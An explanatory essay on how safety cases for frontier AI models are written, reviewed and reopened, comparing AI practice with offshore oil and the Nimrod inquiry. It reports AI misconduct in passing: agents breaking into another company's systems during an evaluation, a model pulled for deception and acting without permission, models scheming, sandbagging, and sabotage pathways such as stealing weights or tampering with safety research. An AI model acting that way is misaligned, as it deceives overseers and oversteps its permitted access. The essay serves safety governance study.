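# Safety Cases for Frontier AI Models: When They Are Written and How They Are Reopened

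## What a safety case is and which decisions it can inform

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, the British government and several AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Someone has to decide whether to train such a model, let employees use it or sell access to it. A safety case gives that person reasons to say yes, laid out so that others can challenge them.

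The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. The standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument about a given application in a given environment. AISI's researchers apply this to training as well as deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the usual, narrower definition, an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy". A developer who follows the narrower definition can finish training a dangerous model without having made any safety argument.

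### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an explainer for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that neither test results nor a list of good practices the developer followed is a safety case. The writer has to explain why those results are enough, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until convinced by the explanation.

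Buhl, Sett and colleagues also list scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a separate component. In their sketch, the developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for some additional training. Once changes to the model exceed those margins, the developer must write a new case.

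The same sketch states its claim as a number, requiring the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does not use a number, on the grounds that nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably and that a figure would suggest more rigor than exists. That seems right for now, since no set of test scores can establish a probability that low. But "unacceptable risk" is a vague phrase, and a writer who already knows which answer the company wants can stretch it to fit.

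A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of the argument. Writers of safety cases try to list defeaters themselves because evidence rarely proves a claim outright, and readers can use the list to see where to challenge the argument.

### A small example: the novice and the cyberattack

Goemans and colleagues worked their template out for hacking. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly, so they break it down until they reach something testable. They separate familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. For the familiar kinds they describe scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and they start with the easiest: a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so performs as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", one rung up. If the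 model cannot help even there, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. (One can doubt this. A model might speed up an expert's work and leave the novice as lost as before, and Goemans and colleagues want later work to cover attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.)

The claim about the novice divides into two sub-claims, one about finding weaknesses and one about exploiting them. For each, evaluators assemble a set of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first set has 50 challenges. Novices with only internet search solve 5 of them, and apprentices solve 20. Novices working with the model solve 9, and the model alone, running as an agent, solves 11. Results on the second set are similar. These results are evidence for the bottom claim, that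 the model does not bring a novice up to apprentice level on these exercises.

To argue from the scores back to the safety case's main claim, the writer needs further claims that the scores cannot establish. The exercises have to resemble the real work, and the apprentices' score has to be the right threshold. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's best performance. This is called elicitation, and it may take many rounds of trying prompts, tools and extra training.

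Suppose that three months later an outside researcher connects the same model to better scaffolding, and it solves 27 of the 50. The old score of 11 is still an accurate record of that day's test, and the model has not changed. But the score no longer shows that the model lacks the capability, and every claim that depended on that inference loses its support. The defeater here is under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues list others, including evaluators choosing tasks the model does badly because the company wants to launch, and a model deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging.

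The example is an inability argument: the model is safe because it could not do the harm even without safeguards. This is the simplest kind of argument, but Buhl and colleagues expected models to outgrow it. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards stop the model from doing harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). Models may already have reached that point for cyberattacks. OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Methods for the other kinds of argument are much less mature. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for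 a frontier system, so developers currently produce partial cases and sketches.

### Documents that people confuse with it

AI developers already publish a good deal about safety, and little of it is a safety case in this sense.

| | What it covers | Who writes or runs it | Who reads it or acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One model in one setting | The developer's staff | A challenger, then whoever makes the decision |
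| Safety framework | All the developer's frontier models | The developer, as standing policy | Staff who apply it, governments, the public |
| System card | One model's tests, risks and safeguards | The developer, usually at release | Customers, researchers, the public |
| Risk report | The risk from one model or several, periodically or for one occasion | The developer | Leadership and outside readers, depending on the developer's rules |
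| Deployment review | Whether the developer may use or release a model | Internal committees and executives | The teams that must carry out the decision |

A safety case is most similar to a safety framework, in which a developer sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies of this kind and finds that they also contain conditions for halting development or deployment. A developer can use a safety case to show that one model meets the framework, but this shows only that the company followed its own rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues want the writer to defend the framework as well, for instance by explaining why a model just under a capability threshold is safe enough to release.

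According to the same paper, system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments. They report the scores but leave the reader to supply the reasoning.

A deployment review is a procedure that can take place with or without a safety case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind names several internal councils that may have to approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

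### The points at which someone decides to go on

Public release is one of at least five decisions about a model, although people tend to speak of it as "the" decision. The developer knows different things at each decision.

**Pretraining** is the first stage, in which the model learns general abilities from an enormous body of data. Before the run starts there is no model to test, so any safety case written then is mostly about a prediction. The developer can draw on results from earlier models, forecasts from past trends, and its own plans for data and security. Buhl, Sett and colleagues still want the developer to sketch the argument at this point, because some safeguards, such as filtering the training data, are only available early.

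The next stage is **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Staff can now test saved copies of the model during the run, but they can only forecast how the rest of the run will change its behavior. By this stage the model is also running code and using tools, so it can cause harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The following month OpenAI said that it had paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards from smaller runs and evaluations. A developer can therefore gather some evidence about a big run before committing to it, but doing so delays the run.

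**Internal deployment** means use by the developer's own staff and systems. At this stage the developer has a trained model and test results, and it starts to learn what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, employees saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Safety documents do not always cover internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to Californian and EU definitions of the models it covers, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it has deployed internally.

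**External release** is the decision most documents address. By then the developer has its fullest set of test results and some experience of internal use, but it hasn't yet seen what a large and inventive public will do with the model. It may still decide against release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of how OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to push ahead without asking the user's permission. The company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which would return it to an earlier decision point.

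**Later modification** covers all changes after that, such as further training, new tools or wider access. The developer now has a record of real use. If the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, staff can measure the actual rate. They may also find that the model no longer quite matches its description in the case.

OpenAI groups these into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own good behavior as access widens. The argument for safety therefore has to change with each stage, so a case for one stage does not carry over to the next.

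A developer learns more about a model between planning it and releasing it, but usually has fewer ways to act on what it learns. Before pretraining, the developer can still change everything but has almost no evidence to guide its choices. After release, it knows much more, but customers depend on the model. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that constitute it), anyone may have copied them, and no one can recall them.

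### Writer, challenger, decision-maker

A safety case needs a reader with the power to reject it. Buhl and colleagues describe a three-step process in which the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers receive it. Inside a company, a dedicated team could write the case, a separate team could review it, and senior management could make the decision. For licensing decisions, the same regulator sometimes reviews the case and makes the decision.

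In AISI's version, from Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, a red team reviews the safety case to find what is wrong with it. The red team either rejects the case and returns it to the writer with comments, or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker, who has the same choice. A case may go through several rounds of review before anyone acts on it.

It is hard to find a good reviewer to challenge a safety case. An internal safety team knows the models but works for the company that wants to launch them, while an outside ethics board is more independent but has less time and less hands-on experience. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report that in other industries, errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort safety cases when there is no capable reviewer. One remedy they mention is to have a third party write an opposing "risk case" for the decision-maker to read alongside the safety case.

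Safety cases can also inform decisions during development and after release. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe an engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help stealing from a bank. If the developer has maintained a safety case throughout development, the engineers can check what its argument requires of them. In another of their examples, someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) on social media. The incident team checks whether the safety case from the model's public launch covers this situation and decides whether the existing safeguards are sufficient.

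That second example depends on the company being willing to act on what it finds. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They also list developers' strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market as a defeater of their own argument.

The diagram of the loop between writer and challenger has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show when the red team sends a case back. That could be a year before launch or the day before, when the company has already promised the model to customers. So anyone who receives a safety case needs to ask whether it was written while the decision was still open, and what would make anyone return to it afterwards.

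## Why it matters whether the case is written before the decision

Engineers who specialize in safety cases have long wanted the writing to start while designers can still change the system. Bishop and Bloomfield, who helped found the field, wrote in 2000 that work on the case should be part of system development and should continue for as long as the system exists. The reasoning behind this view has four steps:

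1. A safety case begun early can change the system it describes.
2. Once a company has decided to go ahead, the case can reach only one conclusion.
3. A writer who knows the required conclusion will look for evidence that supports it and pass over evidence that doesn't.
4. So a favorable case written after the decision tells a reader less about whether the system is safe.

A favorable safety case is weaker evidence of safety when it is written after the decision, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 percent of systems are safe, and that while companies are still undecided, their staff produce a favorable case for 95 percent of the safe systems and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. A reader who knows only that a system's case was favorable can be about 93 percent confident that the system is safe. Now suppose the companies have already decided, and staff produce a favorable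 case for every safe system and 95 percent of the unsafe ones. A favorable case then raises the reader's confidence only from 80 percent to about 81 percent.

Writing up a test result after the decision doesn't make it false, but the writer may have picked only the flattering results. A reader who sees only the verdict can't check for this. A reader who knew about every test the company ran could, but few people outside a company know that.

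The steps leading to that conclusion can also fail. An early case changes nothing if the designers never read it. A late date doesn't prove that the decision was closed, because a company can reverse itself late, as OpenAI did when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Courts have developed tests for whether a decision was still open. Writers may also favor their own conclusion whether or not anyone has made a decision. Two accidents, on an oil platform and on a military aircraft, have shaped how engineers think about these questions.

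### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which recommended that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their installations. Under the British rules that followed, an operator submits documents to the regulator at successive stages and may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator must then review the case at least every five years.

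In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson writes that Cullen kept some fixed rules and added safety cases to them. Wilkinson worked for the British offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001 and helped develop the regime. He argues that rule-writers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. The operator therefore decides what its case argues, and the regulator scrutinizes it.

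Australia has a similar system. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes how operators there produce the case at the design stage and use the first hazard analysis to modify the design. This is the clearest example of a safety case changing the system it covers. Submitting documents in stages also makes it easier for the regulator to refuse a project. Both sides have more freedom before the platform is built, because afterwards the operator will fight hard for acceptance and the regulator will know how much a refusal would cost.

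It is much harder to show that the rules prevented accidents. Zotov claims that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after the regime began. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, claimed nearly the opposite, that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson could find no source for her statement. But the official statistics he cites in reply begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they can't be used to compare accidents before and after it. Major accidents are also too rare for anyone to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else that changed.

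The evidence about what happened inside companies is somewhat better. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organizations had never examined their operations so rigorously. Those operations already existed, so a company can learn something useful from a case about a system it has already built. This counts slightly against the first step of the argument.

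In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked at the evidence on safety cases across industries and judged it poor. The main earlier study relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues outline a better study of aircraft software, which would compare a safety case with a detailed hazard log and with standard certification paperwork, counting software-related safety events over five years. Even that study would compare kinds of assurance, not early cases with late ones. The argument for writing the case early therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and accident histories, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of timing.

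### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the lawyer who led the independent inquiry. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists underlying design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that the inquiry considered crucial.

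BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod fleet's safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Their work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings as reported in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They concluded that the aircraft was safe, but eighteen months later one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire.

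Haddon-Cave's report found that the case "missed the key dangers", above all the risk of a catastrophic fire. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same report, criticizes management because nobody had monitored trends in leaks or analyzed past duct failures, which might have pointed to that risk.

The report blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because of this assumption, the writers set out to show from old design data and other historical documents that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains. Haddon-Cave called this kind of work "archaeological". Neither QinetiQ, the independent adviser, nor the ministry asked the questions that would have exposed the problem. Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but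 it is weak evidence about a rare failure, especially in an aging aircraft.

Safety engineers often cite the Nimrod as a warning against late safety cases, and it supports the third step of the argument well but the second less well. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The decision to fly Nimrods was decades old, but the ministry could still have modified or grounded them. So even a case written very late could have saved 14 lives if the people writing it had believed they might find something, but they had concluded from the aircraft's long service record that they wouldn't.

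### Leveson's objection

Writing a safety case earlier may not reduce bias if the bias comes from what the writer expects to find. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects that this assignment is itself biased. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for support and ignore what contradicts it, however early they start. Leveson also complains that safety work starts too late, so she is not defending late cases.

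Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown an unbiased safety case to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. Feakins and colleagues cite a similar worry about AI from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms researchers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

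White, an engineer who had written several safety cases, answered the charge of confirmation bias in a mailing-list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014). White conceded that writers start out intending to argue that the system is safe, and that perhaps nobody would begin without that expectation, but said they can still claim only what the evidence supports. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a biased writer can describe every piece of evidence honestly and still never look for the piece that matters. The Nimrod safety case could have quoted its documents accurately and still missed the fire risk.

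A stronger reply to Leveson's criticism is to make the search for problems part of writing the case. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts much of the criticism and designs a method to address it. Engineers usually leave challenges to a reviewer, who sees the case once it is complete. Hawkins wants the writers to list the serious ways each level of the argument could be wrong and deal with them before starting the next level.

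His example is an insulin pump. The claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the hazard log, a running list of ways it could hurt someone, has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The writers then challenge their own work. They ask whether users might modify the pump, and they reject this challenge because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. They also ask whether the log is complete, and find that it isn't, because experience with earlier pumps has shown that patients can be allergic to the materials. They add allergic reactions to the log and a new branch to the argument, and they plan a system for users to report hazards that nobody foresaw.

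Hawkins would keep a record of failed challenges as well as successful ones, so that readers can see what the writers considered. People outside the project would then review the case, ideally at several points during development. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) similarly recommends actively searching for defeaters and, where useful, writing a full counter-case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that engineers disagree about how much confidence a list of resolved defeaters should give. A long list may come from a thorough search, or from a writer who chose doubts that were easy to answer.

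Wilkinson agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias but thinks she gives regulators too little attention. He says this bias is why Britain and Australia insist on rigorous challenge by a capable public body. Frontier AI developers have internal reviewers and some outside testers, but their safety cases don't yet face anything like the offshore regulator, which can keep a platform from operating.

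Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to change the assignment itself, as he recalled in a 2017 speech (Haddon-Cave (2017)). Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues, in an influential early paper on safety cases for AI, suggest reviewing the two side by side. Reviewing both may still be a good idea, but it has little support from engineering practice.

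Leveson's objection shows that an early case can be biased too, which makes the difference between early and late cases smaller but doesn't remove it. Hawkins points out that problems found after the project has committed itself to a design are slow and expensive to fix, so an early writer, though perhaps just as biased, has less to lose by admitting a fault. If the pump's engineers learn about allergies before they choose the materials, they can choose different ones, but if they learn after 10,000 pumps have shipped, they have a strong reason to decide that the allergy is rare.

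### What frontier AI safety cases have left out

Feakins and colleagues come from the engineering tradition, and they think AI researchers have borrowed its vocabulary without much of its method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases are written too late. In engineering, a safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system goes out of use. In the AI papers they surveyed, the typical case is written after development and argues that the model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behavior. They contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are one check among many.

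Clymer and colleagues tie the safety case to a "deployment window" and say only that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover choices that developers don't revisit when they test a model for release. For example, a developer might change its training to limit what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Before anyone builds a new architecture, managers might ask whether it would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

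They also object to dividing the work into separate documents, such as the "pretraining safety case" proposed by Hilton and colleagues, because the stages affect one another. This objection is in tension with the stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI describes, but a developer can probably satisfy both by keeping one case throughout and updating it for each decision. They are right that separate documents are risky, because a release case that takes the trained model as given will not cover whether the developer should have trained it differently.

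The second omission is the routine risk management that normally underlies the argument. Engineers identify hazards, try to eliminate them, reduce those they can't eliminate, and record what remains. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues work through a short example for CBRN weapons:

- The model has dangerous knowledge because its training data includes relevant material, and the developer can't remove all of it from so large a collection.
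- The developer trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses harmful requests, but this is imperfect.
- The developer adds deliberative alignment, a form of training that teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
- The risk owner decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users, which training on human feedback can cause.

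Feakins and colleagues say that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have already implicitly made an argument of this kind. The two organizations reported that deliberative alignment could cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, but someone still has to take responsibility for the scheming that remains.

A hazard log would also force developers to decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens to a fault that exists long before it causes such harm, such as a slightly wrong goal learned in training. A log begun during development would record the fault when staff first noticed it, whereas a case written at release, with a catastrophe as its threshold, might leave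 it out.

Feakins and colleagues also make smaller criticisms. Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more likely. They also object that the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but omits the argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

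Some of their own advice is doubtful. They note that a tiny chance of human extinction seems to imply an infinitely severe risk, and as a remedy they suggest a British principle under which a developer must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate, so a developer following the principle could never stop reducing risk. They also diagram an example argument for two hazards, CBRN capabilities and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence in it comes from published research by many groups, so the diagram shows what a whole-life case would look like but not that a developer could complete one for a real model.

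Their argument is partly about consistency. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, so they lose that justification if they drop the methods those industries use. This is fair, but it proves less than it seems to, because a 2021 review found little evidence for the methods themselves. Habli co-wrote both that review and this paper.

### Publishing early and revising

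Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that nobody yet knows how to write a good safety case for AI, and that a mature method could be decades away. The engineering tradition assumes that this knowledge already exists. American nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of events, those that damage the reactor core. Drug trials measure predefined effects on health. The possible harms from AI are broader and vaguer, and the worst involve systems that did not exist when he wrote, so researchers had no accidents or failure rates to study. He warns that by the time dangerous systems exist to supply the evidence, the risks may already be significant.

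Karnofsky rejects both halting AI development until risk management matures and postponing regulation until it does. He wants companies to treat their safety practices the way they treat products, by publishing a rough version, finding out what is wrong with it, and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind presented its 2024 framework as exploratory and said it expected to revise it. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about missing rigor and more about how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them.

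Nobody can yet write a complete safety case, so a developer that waits until it can will write nothing before training and will make its most consequential choices without a safety argument. A rough case written before training would at least show which assumptions the developer made and which results would prove them wrong.

However, Karnofsky's proposal to release safety practices early is easy to misuse as a justification for releasing a model early and working out the safety argument later. Companies can iterate on products because a bad version usually does limited damage and they can replace it, but that is not true of a model that helps someone build a weapon, or of published weights. His premise is also dated, since OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability suggests that at least some of the dangers he called hypothetical are now close enough to test for.

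Karnofsky and the engineers both want developers to start writing the case early and keep working on it, though he would accept a much rougher document. They disagree about how much a developer must know before it goes ahead. That should depend on whether the developer could undo the decision. A rough case may be enough for a small training run that staff can stop, but it is a poor basis for publishing weights.

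Revising a safety case can also introduce bias. Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 60 percent of a set of biology tasks, and the new model solves 64 percent. The developer may have a good reason to raise the threshold to 70 percent, such as experts finding that the tasks are easier than they seemed, or it may just want to launch. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but they can at least ask whether the developer kept the earlier version, dated the change and recorded the reasons for it, much as Hawkins wants writers to keep the history of their challenges. Without those records, even a case started before training can be rewritten to fit a decision the developer has already made.

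## When developers have written their safety documents relative to release

Developers of frontier models often publish a system card on the day they release a model. They have also published cards weeks late, and OpenAI released at least one widely used model without a card. The table covers ten releases from 2024 to early 2026. The release date is the first day people outside the company could use the model, including as a preview, and a gap of 0 means the document came out the same day.

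| Model | Developer | Release | Safety document | Gap in days | Did outside testers have the final version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | System card, August 8, 2024 | 87 | Testers had successive versions |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 23, 2024 | Model card | 0 | Unclear |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2, 2025 | System card, February 25, 2025 | 23 | Unclear |
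| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | System card | 0 | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 25, 2025 | Model card, April 16, 2025 | 22 | Unclear |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | No system card | – | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 22, 2025 | System card | 0 | One group had an early version |
| | | | Sabotage risk report, October 28, 2025 | 159 | |
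| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9, 2025 | Model card, August 20, 2025 | 42 | None reported at release |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | System card | 0 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | System card | 0 | Unclear |
| | | | Sabotage risk report, February 10, 2026 | 5 | |

Five of the ten models had a card on the day of release, four got one between 22 and 87 days later, and GPT-4.1 never got one. Several of these releases are well known because critics complained about them, so the proportions can't be generalized to the whole industry.

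Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on a label the company chose for its own product, and customers were already using both models.

Deep research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticize the company for rating the agent's underlying model, o3, as "medium" risk while only promising a system card. Readers couldn't check the rating until the card appeared.

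A card published on time can still leave out much of what a reader needs. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test a model twice, once without its safeguards to see what it could do and once with them to see whether they work. They found that most companies reported only one of the two. Google's card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards on, and Anthropic reported the capabilities of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refuse requests, but not how well the safeguards worked. The 0 beside Llama 3.1 in the table means only that Meta published on time. Meta said that it had tested the model for help with weapons of mass destruction, but offered only a vague statement that it had found no meaningful uplift.

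Their own small experiment shows why a reader needs both tests. They tested four models on dangerous chemistry with a standard set of questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent.

The last column of the table is mostly "unclear" because developers tend to name their outside testers without making clear which version they tested. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4. A former employee also objected that the company tested earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical and that automation had made testing faster.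 Both replies could be true, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, so a week-long test would miss them.

One advantage of testing an early version is that the developer can still change the model. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and wrote that it believed later changes in training had largely solved the problem. Apollo's review may well have improved the model, but the table shows only that the system card was published on the day of release.

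### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4

The longest gap in the table is for a different kind of document, Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work people gave it or escape their control. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Bowman and his colleagues at Anthropic assessed that risk. He considers the report the first document from a frontier developer that one could reasonably call a safety case for risks of this kind. Anthropic called it a risk report because in other industries "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI doesn't have.

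The report is about 60 pages long and argues that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4 is very low. The team had expected to make three largely independent arguments, from inability, trustworthiness and control, but none was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do a good deal of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out rare conversations in which something makes a model act out of character. No frontier developer, including Anthropic, had all the infrastructure needed for a convincing argument from monitoring.

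So the team started from the harms instead, listing nine representative pathways to catastrophe, each defined by the critical action the model would have to take. In one, the model tampers with safety research results, in another it steals its own weights, and in a third it sabotages government decision-making. The team then turned its evidence into a few dozen small claims, for example that a particular monitoring mechanism would catch a certain kind of behavior. For each pathway, the team wrote a couple of pages explaining how these claims together implied that the risk was low.

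This method works only if ruling out the nine pathways rules out sabotage more broadly, and the team kept revising the list until they were reasonably confident that it did. Hawkins's engineers had the same difficulty with their insulin pump, whose hazard log left out allergies.

Most of the work was finding out how Anthropic itself operates. The team had to talk to hundreds of people to learn such things as who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, whether anyone would get paged, and how quickly they would respond. A separate team at Anthropic then checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR received a longer, unredacted version, could request information from many parts of the company, and wrote its own review. Both groups disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

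The work took about six months, up to late October, so some of it may have come before the release on May 22. But by the time Anthropic published the argument, customers had been using the model for five months and the company had released three newer models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

By October, the report could no longer affect Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 in May or the protections the model had over the summer. In principle it could still have led the company to restrict or withdraw the model, but its finding of very low risk gave no reason to do so. Its practical value was in showing Anthropic what to fix. The team discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, was essential to the argument for two or three of the pathways. They also realized that an interpretability method (a way of inspecting what happens inside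 a model) that the company had not been prioritizing could make part of the case much stronger.

A favorable case for a model already on sale deserves some suspicion, for the reasons the Nimrod illustrates. In this report's favor, its writers looked for weak points and found some, and METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, could see the evidence for itself. Bowman doesn't defend the timing; he wants the company to get much faster and advises other developers to start very early.

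Anthropic did get faster, publishing its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 five days after the model's release. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Its rules at the time required an argument about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy log that it judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence, so it wrote the report anyway. It called the published report the "external-facing version", which implies that staff also had an internal version, perhaps before the launch. The publication date is therefore only the latest date by which the analysis could have been finished.

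### What the companies promise about timing

Anthropic has since separated its main risk assessment from individual model releases. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it rewrote in February and last revised in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and explicitly not with each new release. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

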